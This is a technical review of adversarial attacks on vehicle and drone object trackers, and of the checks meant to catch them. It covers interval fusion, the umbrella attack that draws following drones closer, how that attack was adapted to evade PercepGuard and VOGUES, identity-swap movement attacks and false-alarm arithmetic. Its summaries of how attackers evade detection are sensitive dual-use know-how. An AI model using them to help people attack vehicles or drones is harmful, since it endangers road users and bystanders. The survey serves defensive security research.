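Limiting the average innovation as well gives a tighter bound. The earlier acceleration limit of 8 m/s² corresponds to an average innovation of 0.8 m over ten frames. Under this limit, pushing early shifts the track more than pushing constantly, because early innovations have more time to move it through the estimated velocity. The worst-case attack uses the whole gate for five frames, 0.5 m in the sixth and nothing after that. It shifts the track by 9.45 m, which is still more than two lanes.

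### Interval fusion

Redundant sensors can give a bound that doesn't grow with time. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) represents each measurement as an interval that contains the true value whenever the sensor is working correctly. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the fused interval runs from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f of the reported intervals. It must contain the true value, because at least n − f sensors are working correctly and the true value lies in all of their intervals.

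For example, suppose at most one of three sensors is false, and the two honest sensors place an object at [4, 6] and [5, 7] metres. The table shows how the result depends on the third sensor, which the attacker controls.

| False sensor reports | Fused interval | Does the false report overlap it? |
|---|---|---|
| [9, 11] | [5, 6] | No |
| [7.1, 9.1] | [5, 6] | No |
| [6.9, 8.9] | [5, 7] | Yes |
| [5.9, 9] | [5, 7] | Yes |

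A report that doesn't overlap the fused interval must be false, so the system can discard that sensor. In the last two rows, the attacker avoids being discarded and doubles the width of the result. However, no false report can exclude the true value, which lies in [5, 6].

Moving the false report by only 0.2 m, from the second row to the third, makes the result jump from [5, 6] to [5, 7]. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a proof-checking program to verify that the fused interval contains the truth, but warned that such jumps could pass through to a vehicle's controls. He preferred a later rule by Schmid and Schossmaier, which takes the (f + 1)th largest lower bound and the (f + 1)th smallest upper bound. It gives [5, 7] in every row, which avoids the jump, but its interval is sometimes wider than necessary.

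How far an attacker can widen the fused interval depends on the share of false sensors. Marzullo proves that if fewer than a third are false, the fused interval is no wider than some honest sensor's interval. If fewer than half are false, it is no wider than some sensor's interval, but that sensor may be false. If half or more are false, its width has no limit. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, add that when fewer than half are false, the width never exceeds the sum of the widths of the two widest honest intervals.

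They also prove that an attacker can worsen the worst case by controlling the most precise sensors, but not by controlling the least precise ones. In the earlier example of a car 30 m ahead, intervals extending three standard deviations either side of each measurement are [24, 36] for the camera, [29, 32] for the radar and [28.5, 31.5] for an uncompromised LiDAR. These fuse to [28.5, 32]. An attacker who controls the camera cannot widen the fused interval, because it already covers everything the other two sensors report. An attacker who controls the LiDAR can report [24, 27] and stretch the result to [24, 32]. Ivanov and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the most precise sensors first.

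The order in which sensors report also matters, because an attacker who has seen the other measurements can place a false interval more effectively. Ivanov and colleagues tested this on a ground robot with three speed sensors, one of them under attack. The fused speed interval averaged 0.40 m/s wide when the most precise sensors reported first and 0.65 m/s in the reverse order.

For tracking, the main advantage is that errors do not accumulate. Each frame's interval contains the object's true position regardless of what the attacker did in earlier frames, and those frames can only narrow the interval. If the object was in [5, 6] m and can move at most 0.5 m per frame, it must now be in [4.5, 6.5] m, so the system can discard any part of the new interval outside that range.

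The guarantee requires intervals that always contain the true value, which are hard to find. If a sensor's errors are normally distributed, an interval of three standard deviations either side misses the true value 0.27% of the time. With two uncompromised sensors, at least one misses it in about one frame in 185, or every 19 seconds at ten frames per second. If the third sensor is under attack, the guarantee does not cover those frames. Park, Ivanov and colleagues extend the method to sensors that have brief faults unrelated to attacks, and detect attacks from inconsistencies between pairs of sensors. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors are measuring the same object, so it does not cover association errors.

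### How many sensors may be false

Interval fusion combines sensors that measure the same quantity. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study the more general case in which sensors measure different parts of the state, such as position and speed, over several frames. They prove that a system can recover the true state despite q false sensors exactly when

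number of sensors that respond to z > 2q, for every z ≠ 0

Here z is the difference between two possible states, and a sensor responds if that difference changes its reading in at least one frame. The condition is necessary because if only 2q sensors could distinguish two states, an attacker could falsify q of them and make the readings fit both states equally well.

With p sensors, q is therefore always less than p/2. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems reach the largest whole number below this limit, which is zero for two sensors, one for three or four, and two for five.

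"Almost all" excludes some realistic cases. Suppose a car has two position sensors and a third that measures only the object's speed. If two possible states differ only in position, only the two position sensors can distinguish them, so q must be zero. If an attacker shifts one position sensor's readings by a constant 3 m, the two position sensors disagree, and the speed reading doesn't show which one is wrong.

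The theorem assumes noiseless measurements, known linear motion and an attacker who keeps control of the same sensors throughout. A pedestrian who turns suddenly violates the motion assumption. Later work, including *Secure State Estimation* (2015), allows for noise. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) also requires an honest majority, but doesn't require a known bound on the noise.

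These results assume a limit on the number of false sensors, not attacks, so a single object that fools two sensors, like the traffic cone designed by Cao and colleagues, counts twice.

### Verifying a whole tracker

The bounds so far treat the detector as a source of arbitrary errors. Huang, Zhou and colleagues analysed a complete tracker, including its neural networks, in *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (2020). The tracker uses aerial video that covers about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames per second, with each vehicle less than 10 pixels across. It finds moving patches by subtracting the background, and neural networks decide which patches are vehicles. A Kalman filter then follows one vehicle, using the detection nearest to its prediction if that detection is inside the gate.

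The attacker can make detections disappear by altering pixels. To make the track jump to another vehicle, the attacker must erase every detection closer to the track's predicted position than that vehicle is. This leaves a finite number of choices in each frame, so a program can list every path the track could take and add up the size of the pixel changes each path requires.

Huang and colleagues define two properties:

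- **Robustness** is the lowest attack cost that pushes the total deviation, added up over all frames, above a chosen limit. A higher value is better.
- **Resilience** is the smallest peak deviation from which the track fails to return to its original path by the end. A higher value is again better.

A track may have a small error throughout, or it may go far off course and then recover. It can recover because the filter keeps its velocity estimate. In one example, a track jumped to a vehicle in the opposite lane, but its next predictions still moved in the original direction, and the track returned to the right vehicle.

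In the main example, the attacker could interfere at steps 6 to 8 of a 20-step track. The program found 17 possible paths, including the original. Deviation combines the errors in position (in pixels) and velocity (in pixels per frame). The researchers set the limit for total deviation at 120 and counted a track as recovered if its final deviation was at most 1. The table shows five of the attacked paths.

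| Path | Attack cost | Total deviation | Peak deviation | Final deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 |
| 13 | 18.53 | 58.47 | 27.44 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 |

Path 11 gives both the robustness value, 6.81, and the resilience value, 53.65. Of the 16 attacked paths, eight exceeded the deviation limit and six never recovered. Attacks that took more effort were not necessarily more harmful. Path 13 took almost three times as much effort as path 11 but did little damage, because the harm depends on which vehicle the track jumps to.

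Huang and colleagues overstate the robustness value when they present it as a guarantee that no attack can succeed with smaller changes. They calculated the size of the changes with existing attack algorithms. A better algorithm might erase the same detections with smaller changes, and the value for path 11 would then fall below 6.81. The list of paths is complete only for attacks that remove detections. It leaves out false detections and shifted boxes, which tracker hijacking uses.

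Scale also limits verification. The researchers prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the attacker had three choices per frame, there would be 27 possible paths after three frames and about 59,000 after ten. The experiments covered only attacks lasting a few frames.

The analysis led to two improvements. The first is a monitor that raises an alarm when the filter's uncertainty increases, which happens when no detection matches the track. The second adds Kalman filters that follow nearby vehicles, so that the main track cannot take over their detections. Together, these eliminated all 16 attacked paths in the example. The extra filters helped less on curved roads, where the constant-velocity prediction is poor. Huang and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for the monitor, which would also raise an alarm after an ordinary missed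 detection.

### Why a certificate for each frame is not enough

Researchers have certified object detectors more thoroughly than trackers. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gave the first provable protection against patches that hide objects, and tested it on three image datasets, including the driving dataset KITTI. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) makes masked copies of an image, at least one of which hides the whole patch, and runs an ordinary detector on them. This does not require knowing the patch's shape, size or position. For a given object, the procedure can prove that the system will detect it whatever the patch's pattern, as long as the patch is within the stated limits.

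This would make some hijackings harder, because the attacker could no longer erase the real box. But it does not bound the track's error, for several reasons:

- The certificate guarantees that the detector finds the real object, not that it reports no false ones. If a false box is closer to the prediction, the tracker may choose it.
- Detecting an object is not the same as locating it precisely. A mask may cover part of a car, so the box may cover only the visible part.
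- The certificate holds for some objects in some images. Frames without one are likely to come in runs, for example while a pedestrian is far away, and hijacking takes only two or three frames in a row.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found the same gap when they tested the aerial tracker in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*. The complete system withstood some attacks that fooled its neural networks, but it also had uncertainty that analysing the networks alone could not reveal.

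A stronger certificate for each frame could bound the tracking error. Suppose it guaranteed that the detection the tracker uses is always within c metres of the real object. Under the same motion assumptions as before, the error of the filter with gains of 0.5 and 0.1 would never exceed about 1.2c, however long the attack lasted. With c = 0.6 m, the limit would be about 0.7 m, compared with 14.25 m after ten frames for the gate alone. The gate's bound grows because it limits distance from the prediction, which the attacker can move, whereas the certificate would limit distance from the real object.

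*Median smoothing* can certify a box's position, and *Detection as Regression* (2020) used it for the first certified defense of an object detector. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each and takes the median of each box coordinate. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the squares of the attacker's pixel changes sum to at most σ². The median for the unaltered image then lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the values for the attacked image. The defender estimates those percentiles from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Each copy also requires another run of the detector. The paper leaves defense against patches, which change a few pixels a great deal, to future work.

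### Certified tracking in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a tracker in 2025 or 2026 with a certified bound on its position error. In their 2025 paper on the umbrella attack, Xie and colleagues wrote that they knew of no certified defense for single-object trackers. Existing methods mostly address misclassification, and Xie and colleagues considered them hard to adapt because trackers have different outputs and their attackers have different goals. The image filters that Bouzidi and colleagues tested in 2026 have no proven bound. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) suggests checking for outliers over time, but this check also has no certificate.

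The closest work covers related problems. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses smoothing to bound how far a predicted path can move when an attacker changes the input by a limited amount. The paper certifies only the forecast, not the track it starts from, but a similar method could apply to a tracker's output. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) bounds how far an attacker can shift a single number predicted by a smoothed neural network. That number could be a box coordinate, but the association step, which chooses between boxes, would need a separate proof.

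## Adaptive attacks on the checks, 2025 to 2026

If a check has no robustness certificate, the best evidence for it is that capable attackers have tried to evade it and failed. The defenses' designers ran most of the adaptive tests described so far, and they have less reason than outsiders to look for the strongest attack. Since 2025, other groups have had more success evading the checks.

A check that uses only a track's motion and class can detect a false output only if it makes the track implausible, like a "person" who keeps pace with a car at 40 mph. An attacker who needs only a plausible false output, such as a car ahead that seems to change lanes, can therefore evade the check.

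### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

Xie and colleagues attacked drones that follow one chosen person. Such a drone judges its distance by the size of the bounding box around the person. If the box shrinks, the drone flies forward until the box returns to its original size. When the attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern, the tracker draws a smaller box inside the umbrella. A box half as tall makes the drone halve its distance. The attacker could be a criminal bringing down a police drone or a stalking victim bringing down the stalker's drone.

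The tests used three consumer drones, each flown ten times. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away and came within the 9 m range of a net gun in 60% of flights. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, which follow at about 2 m, came within 0.5 m, close enough to crash, in 60% and 80% of flights respectively. An ordinary black umbrella had no effect in ten tests. In an announcement by UC Irvine (2026), Xie called for security improvements before such drones are used more widely in critical infrastructure.

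To evade the defenses, the researchers adapted the pattern so that the false box kept a person's proportions and changed gradually, as if the person were walking away. Against VOGUES, the pattern also imitated a person's body parts.

### Alarm rates before and after adaptation

Xie and colleagues sorted five defenses into three types and tested one of each: PercepGuard, which uses bounding boxes; VOGUES, which uses body parts; and VisionGuard, which uses the vehicle's own motion. To test PercepGuard and VOGUES, they digitally inserted the umbrella patterns into drone videos and ran four trackers on the edited videos. The table gives the average alarm rates, apparently per ten-frame window for PercepGuard and per frame for VOGUES.

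| Video | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Unadapted attack | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Adapted attack | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard lost almost all its ability to detect the adapted attack, raising alarms in only 2.8% of cases. The researchers point out that this is below the 5% false alarm rate that Man and colleagues measured in traffic. The 0.7% false alarm rate from the same drone videos is a fairer comparison, and the adapted attack raised alarms four times as often as that. The difference came from two of the four trackers, where the attack raised alarms in 4.2% and 4.9% of cases and benign tracking raised none. With the other two, the attack raised no more alarms than benign tracking did.

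VOGUES still flagged the adapted attack far more often than a person without an umbrella. But it flagged an ordinary umbrella even more often, so an alarm no longer indicated an attack. Xie and colleagues argue that a useful defense has to tolerate umbrellas, because the tracker itself mostly works despite them. If a designer loosened VOGUES's thresholds until ordinary umbrellas passed, many of the adapted attacks would probably pass too.

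The VisionGuard test used a simulated drone that followed a person along a straight line. VisionGuard's prediction model was trained on one benign flight, and VisionGuard was then tested on a second benign flight and one attacked flight, each about 13 seconds long. At some thresholds it raised an alarm on the benign test flight, but it raised none on the attacked flight at any threshold tried. This fits VisionGuard's dependence on flicker, because a single-object tracker produces smooth output and the drone then flies smoothly. Two test flights are too few to estimate alarm rates. Because the simulated drone flew to positions sent by a program, the test also doesn't show how smoothly a real drone would react to a real umbrella.

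### What adaptation cost the attack

Xie and colleagues measured the attack's strength by counting the frames in which the tracker's box lay inside the umbrella, was small enough and had high enough confidence. They averaged the result over a range of size and confidence limits to get a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 can be enough to halve the drone's distance.

| Tracker | Unadapted | Adapted to PercepGuard | Adapted to VOGUES |
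|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 78.7 | 76.8 | 69.4 |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 35.6 | 51.1 | 41.4 |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 50.8 | 53.5 | 40.6 |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 49.1 | 47.6 | 40.5 |
| Average | 53.6 | 57.3 | 48.0 |

Adapting the attack to evade PercepGuard didn't lower its score on average, and adapting it to evade VOGUES lowered the score by about a tenth. The largest drop, from 50.8 to 40.6, is a fifth of the original score, although the researchers describe the effect as within 10%. The rise from 35.6 to 51.1 against one tracker is also odd, because an extra constraint can't improve an attack that is already as strong as possible. The unadapted pattern for that tracker was probably far from the best one. It is therefore uncertain how much adaptation weakens the attack, though the effect looks small.

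The alarm rates and the scores come from separate measurements. Xie and colleagues don't say whether their alarm rates include frames where the attack failed and the tracker would still be following the person normally. Such frames can't explain the fall in PercepGuard's alarm rate from 60.7% to 2.8%, because the adapted attack succeeded about as often as the unadapted one.

### How far the drone results carry over

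This test was outside PercepGuard's intended task because the label "person" was correct. The single-object trackers don't output a class, so Xie and colleagues counted an alarm whenever PercepGuard's network predicted anything other than a pedestrian. The 2.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well PercepGuard would detect a car labelled "person". But the hijacked car tracks in Ma's test also passed PercepGuard, so the result is not limited to drones.

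PercepGuard also received only boxes, and knowing the drone's speed might have helped it. If the drone flies forward and the box keeps its size, the person must be moving away at the drone's speed. In one recorded attack, the DJI Mini 4 Pro flew forward at 5 m/s, which would mean the person was running. A version of PercepGuard that used speed might have predicted "bike" and raised an alarm. But if the drone approached at 1.5 m/s, the person would only seem to be walking away, so using speed would force a slower attack without preventing it.

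Muller and colleagues had not released the VOGUES network that checks whether body parts move naturally, so Xie and colleagues trained their own on videos of human actions. Their version raised false alarms on 3.7% of benign input, close to the 3.29% reported for the original, which suggests a reasonable copy. Xie and colleagues also changed the matching step to suit a tracker that follows one object. Their version compares the tracked box with the nearest box from a separate detector, and their description doesn't include the original's comparison of the number of boxes with the number of bodies. That comparison might have exposed someone whose legs showed below the umbrella, but a person who crouches can hide completely.

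A car's tracker might be harder to fool than the drone's because it depends on a detector in every frame. The adapted attack's pattern did not always fool the detector, and most of the remaining VOGUES alarms came from frames in which it failed.

The flights with commercial drones did not test any of these defenses, and the one pattern that worked on all three drones, shaped roughly like a standing person, had not been adapted to evade them. The flights show that the attack works outdoors, but the evidence that it can evade the checks comes only from edited video and simulation. The researchers did not test PhySense or PhyScout, the other two defenses in the comparison, but they expect the same approach to work against them.

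### Real movement that swaps two identities

Wang and colleagues, some of whom designed PercepGuard and VOGUES, showed that an attacker can transfer their identity to a bystander through movement alone, causing a surveillance system to follow the wrong person.

The attack works because association maximizes total IoU rather than finding the best match for each person. Suppose two people have boxes 40 pixels wide. The attacker has been walking fast and suddenly slows down, so the tracker predicts the attacker's box at 106 pixels but the detector places it at 98. For the bystander, the tracker predicts 100 and the detector gives 104.

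| Pairing | Size of the innovations (pixels) | Total IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 and 4 | 1.48 |
| Swapped | 2 and 2 | 1.81 |

The tracker selects the swapped pairing because it fits the predictions better. The false tracks therefore have smaller innovations than the true ones would have had, so a gate or a limit on average innovation offers no protection. PercepGuard also misses the swap because both people carry the correct label, and VOGUES misses it because each box contains a real body with all its parts in the expected places.

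The swap requires a small error in the bystander's predicted position. If that prediction were perfect, the swapped pairing could at best tie with the correct one, because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality. Ordinary detector noise and changes of perspective usually cause this error.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack in the Carla simulator and in real trials. In the simulator, a program steered the attacker at up to 3.5 m/s and the trackers received exact bounding boxes. In the real trials, people followed one of two simple rules for speeding up or stopping, without seeing the tracker's output. The table gives success rates for pedestrians under a surveillance camera. The figures in brackets show how often identities moved between people when their paths crossed without an attack.

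| Tracker | Simulation | Real, similar clothes | Real, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% (0%) | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | 89% (0%) | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | 92% (0%) | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% (0%) | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | 74% (0%) | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | 84% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

A simulated attack counted as a success only if it caused a lasting exchange of both identities, while a real trial needed just one transferred identity. Success rates in the real trials were still much lower, probably because people can't time their movements as precisely as a program can. The attack sometimes did better with cars, where OC-SORT transferred an identity in 10 of 15 real trials.

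In one simulated case, an attacker and a bystander were walking along the pavement when their identities switched. The bystander's track then contained part of the attacker's path, so it bent towards the road. The driving software Apollo predicted that the bystander would step into the road, and braked hard.

Wang and colleagues suggest measuring depth, using filters that allow for more complicated motion, and comparing appearance, but they did not test any countermeasure as a defense. StrongSORT, which adjusts its filter to each detection's confidence and also compares appearance, resisted the human attackers in all but one of the real pedestrian tests. In that test, which used similar clothes and a camera on a car, the attack succeeded 15% of the time. Even when StrongSORT did not give the attacker's identity to someone else, it often gave the attacker a new one. This happened in 60% of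 the surveillance trials and may be enough for a suspect to get away.

Comparing appearance does not fully solve the problem either. DeepSORT matches detections to tracks mainly by appearance and uses motion only to rule out implausible matches. Even when the two people wore different clothes, it confused them in 22.5% to 30% of crossings without an attack and in 50% to 75% under attack.

An acceleration limit might catch some of the simulated attacks. The published method limits how far the attacker moves in each frame but not how abruptly their velocity changes. At ten frames per second, it would allow an attacker to go from 3.5 m/s in one direction to 3.5 m/s in the other within a single frame, an acceleration of 70 m/s². The real trials can't contain such an acceleration because people carried them out. A stricter limit would raise false alarms whenever someone stops suddenly for an ordinary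 reason, such as answering a phone.

### When plausibility costs the attacker something

PercepGuard and TAME were designed on the expectation that fooling the detector would conflict with passing the check. This conflict exists when the attacker's goal is itself implausible. For example, a patch that makes a detector label a car "person" has to overcome the evidence of the car's shape and movement. If the goal is a believable false movement, staying plausible adds little difficulty and can even help the attack.

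The clearest example is the vehicle camouflage by Ju and colleagues, which makes a car seem to cut in. When they dropped the requirement that the position error grow steadily from frame to frame, the share of attacks that caused hard braking fell from 57.5% to 26.7% with one set of driving software and from 65.0% to 41.7% with another. Prediction software extends a steady movement into the future, so a smooth error does more harm than a jumpy one. In scenes that the camouflage had not been optimized for, 55% to 62% of attacks caused hard braking on average. The paper's highest rate, 87.5%, comes from only eight scenes, which were also used to optimize the camouflage. Ju and colleagues mention consistency checks as a possible defense but did not test any.

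Detecting a plausible falsehood takes evidence that the attacker has not falsified. What would serve depends on the attack:

| Falsehood | Is the track believable? | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A car at 40 mph has the label "person" | No | The track itself |
| The car ahead seems to change lanes | Yes | Its wheels and bumper, still in the old lane |
| A parked car seems to cut in | Yes | Its position according to LiDAR |
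| The person a drone follows seems to walk away | Yes | A separate measurement of distance |
| Two pedestrians exchange identities | Yes | Clothing or other details of appearance |

Attackers can also mislead a tracker by moving the camera itself. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to disturb the gyroscope that steadies a drone's camera. This made the camera turn, and the tracker often switched to another person nearby. The switch happened in 79.1% of real trials overall, and in six of ten flights with a commercial drone that had a sound source attached to its camera mount. A tracker designed to compensate for camera movement did not resist the attack in simulation. Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames per second made the attack less effective because the view shifted less between frames.

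### Replies and newer defenses

There appears to be no published reply to the umbrella attack from the PercepGuard, VOGUES or VisionGuard teams, and no revised version of these defenses that resists it. Xie and colleagues considered an existing defense for single-object trackers, which cleans each image in repeated steps, but judged it too slow for a drone in flight. A rangefinder would address the problem more directly because it would show that the person is closer than the box suggests, but nobody has tested this against the umbrella.

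The most relevant new defense is for vehicles that share sensor data. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) first built an attack in which a malicious vehicle falsifies the data it shares, shifting another car's bounding box by up to 0.5 m per frame. The victim's software extends these shifts into a false lane change. The predicted path was wrong by up to 10 m on average. In a driving simulator, false cut-ins caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios.

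Existing defenses, including MATE, detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. CAD compares the shared picture with what each vehicle sees itself and raises an alarm if they disagree over an area of about 2.7 m². Shifting a 4 m long car sideways by 0.5 m stays below that threshold, because the car covers only 2 m² of new ground. Defenses that compare all the shared data at once miss the attack because it changes less than 0.04% of the locations in the scene.

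Zhang and colleagues therefore designed PoseGuard, which looks for anomalies around each object that could affect the ego vehicle's plans. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, presumably per object. That is a large improvement, but the same researchers built both the attack and the defense, and they describe the contest between attack and defense as unresolved.

An attacker who plans across several frames can still evade a defense that checks several frames. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) reports that the CAD defense detected an older kind of attack on shared data over 98% of the time, but detected an attack that stayed coherent over three frames only 63% of the time.

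*AD²* (2026) describes a detector that compares images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments and learns how they normally agree. This could expose an attacker who alters the image from one camera. It would probably not help against the identity swap, because a pedestrian who really stops walking looks consistent from every angle.

To counter the attack that uses sound, Li and colleagues suggest comparing the camera movement visible in the image with the gyroscope's readings. They did not test this, and they warn that a sophisticated attacker could falsify the visual evidence as well.

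## False alarms and what the cases have in common

Most vehicles will rarely or never meet an attacker, so in everyday use a check's false alarms matter more than the attacks it misses. The table compares the main checks, and its sixth column gives the best result for an attacker who knew about the check.

| Check | What it compares | Attack goals it can reveal | What must be honest | False alarm rate | Best result for an attacker | Time |
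|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square gate | Detection and predicted position | Sudden jumps | The track so far | Rejects 1% of true detections | A slow drift passes | Almost none |
| PercepGuard | Class, and the box's shape and motion | Misclassification | Ego speed, if used | 5% per track | Alarms in 2.8% of windows (umbrella) | About 5 frames |
| VOGUES | Boxes and body parts | Misclassification, hiding, hijacking, suppression | The parts found in the image | 3.29% per sample | 85% succeed undetected (simulated projector) | 43 ms per frame |
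| PhySense | Class, and size, texture, behavior and interactions | Misclassification | Most of the camera's evidence | 5.1% per object sequence | 12% of patterns pass at least once | 41 ms |
| TAME | Appearance and motion | Misclassification | The tracker | 4.1% per sample | 24% undetected | 19 ms |
| VisionGuard | Ego vehicle's motion and its forecast | Any goal, if the attack flickers | Positioning and inertial sensors | 0–3.3% per run | No alarm in one simulated flight | 0.5–3 s from warning to alarm |
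| PhyScout's successor | Feature points and boxes | Hiding and misclassification, after a correct start | The image | Not reported | Not tested | 64–66 ms |
| Camera against LiDAR | Two measured positions | Hiding, invention, false positions | One sensor, and the clocks | 1% per comparison, by design | Over 91% of specially shaped objects hidden from both | Almost none |
| ADoPT | New LiDAR points and earlier scans | Invention | Earlier scans | 4.5% or 9.3% per scan | Not tested | 2.1 s per scan |

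These checks all compare the tracker's output with other evidence about the scene, and they work only if the attacker cannot falsify that evidence too. PercepGuard, VOGUES, PhySense and TAME take most of their evidence from the same camera image as the tracker. VisionGuard and the LiDAR checks use other instruments, but VisionGuard cannot detect a steady attack, and a single object can fool both camera and LiDAR.

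The checks can't be ranked by the sixth column, because the attackers had different goals and equipment. Muller and colleagues, however, compared several defenses against the same stop-sign attack. In that comparison, SCEME had a false alarm rate of 8.33%, while the rule-based pipeline by Gürel and colleagues had no false alarms and detected 93.75% of attacks. PercepGuard is listed with 99% detection and 5% false alarms, the same figures as in its own abstract, so they may not be new measurements.

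### Rates per frame, track and video

Many of the published false alarm rates lie between 3% and 5%, which makes the checks look similar. Converting three of them to alarms per hour shows how different they are:

| System | Published rate | Assumption | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOGUES, driving (corrected rate) | 3.56% per sample | Each sample is a 40-second clip | 3 |
| PercepGuard | 5% per track | 30 new tracks a minute | 90 |
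| ADoPT | 4.5% per scan | 10 scans a second | 1,620 |

A rate per video counts a clip once, however many alarms it contains, so it depends on the clip's length and the number of objects in it. A rate per track depends on traffic. PercepGuard's 90 false alarms an hour would become about 360 with as many objects as the BDD100K videos contain.

A rate per frame or scan counts an error once for every frame or scan it lasts. If each error lasted ten scans, ADoPT's 1,620 false alarms would come from 162 separate errors. Converting one rate into another therefore requires the clip length, the number of tracks and the duration of a typical error, and few of the papers give all three.

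### How many alarms are real

Let a be the share of tracks under attack, d the attack detection rate and f the false alarm rate per track. Then

share of alarms that are real = da / (da + f(1 − a))

Suppose a car's tracker starts 30 new tracks a minute, or 1,800 an hour. At a false-alarm rate of f = 5%, the check raises 90 false alarms an hour. If attackers target one track in 100,000 and the check detects 99% of attacks, 100,000 tracks produce about 5,000 false alarms and one real alarm.

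Even this is optimistic, because one attack per 100,000 tracks means one every 56 hours of driving, which is probably far more often than a typical car would face.

A better attack detection rate hardly helps. Raising d from 99% to 100% leaves the share of alarms that are real at one in 5,000, while cutting f from 5% to 0.5% raises it to one in 500. To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, the check could raise only one per 1.8 million tracks, or about 6 in 10 million. At that rate, which is 90,000 times lower than 5%, about 95% of alarms would be real.

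To show with 95% confidence that a check raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, a tester would need about 3,000 hours with no false alarms, but BDD100K's tracking videos total 18 hours.

Recent studies of runtime monitors, which watch a driving system for errors or danger while it operates, have the same problem. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) at least reports false alarms per minute. A monitor called RiskMonitor-G detected only 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a planned path led to a collision when it raised one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when it raised one every 30 seconds. The paper notes that its 50 minutes of validation driving are too short to measure a rate of one per hour.

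*EvoEye* (2026) used longer recordings, with 12 hours of simulated driving for each type of scenario, and ran the complete Apollo software. But it still set its monitors' thresholds by false positive rate (1% and 5%) rather than by alarms per hour.

### What false braking costs

The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the vehicle responds. For braking, the best evidence comes from investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These investigations concern ordinary errors, not attacks or the checks described here.

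In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) closed an inquiry into 695,000 Tesla cars that sometimes slowed for no visible reason while cruise control or other driver assistance was on. About 25,900 of the cars, or 3.7%, had reports of the problem. They typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. NHTSA identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, but a driverless car has nobody to do that.

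False braking by heavy trucks looks more dangerous. NHTSA (2025) reviewed 347 reports about emergency braking in an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks. Of the reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The manufacturer said that most false activations were very brief and cut the speed by 5 mph. In a 2024 inquiry into Honda's CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to false braking.

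These figures don't give the risk per false braking event, because drivers report only some events and are more likely to report a crash. Data recorded by the vehicles would be better, but the available counts also have gaps. NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise robotaxis and found that they had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The count includes necessary braking, so dividing 10 by 7,632 would not give the crash risk per unnecessary braking event. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* reports that Cruise later recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis.

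Regulators have not set a limit on how many false alarms are acceptable. The US standard for cars built from September 2029, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes tests for false activation, one of which uses a steel plate on the road. In these tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g to the braking a driver would produce, but the standard does not limit how often a car may brake falsely on the road.

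### Requiring repeated alarms

The simplest remedy is to wait for several alarms about the same track. Suppose a check runs once a second and gives a false alarm on 5% of first decisions. If its errors were independent, five false alarms in a row would occur on 3 tracks in 10 million, which meets the target.

Errors on one track are correlated because their cause usually persists. If PercepGuard mistakes a cyclist for a car in one second, it will probably do so again in the next. Its network also carries memory from one decision to the next, so successive decisions share much of their evidence. If 80% of false alarms recur at the next decision, five in a row occur on 2% of tracks, or 37 times an hour. Reaching the target would take 53 alarms in a row, or almost a minute.

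Waiting for even five alarms in a row adds four seconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels 72 m. It also makes intermittent attacks harder to detect. If each decision during an attack has an independent 60% chance of raising an alarm, only 8% of such attacks raise five in a row. Requiring any three alarms in five decisions would catch 68%, but independent errors alone would then cause about two false alarms an hour.

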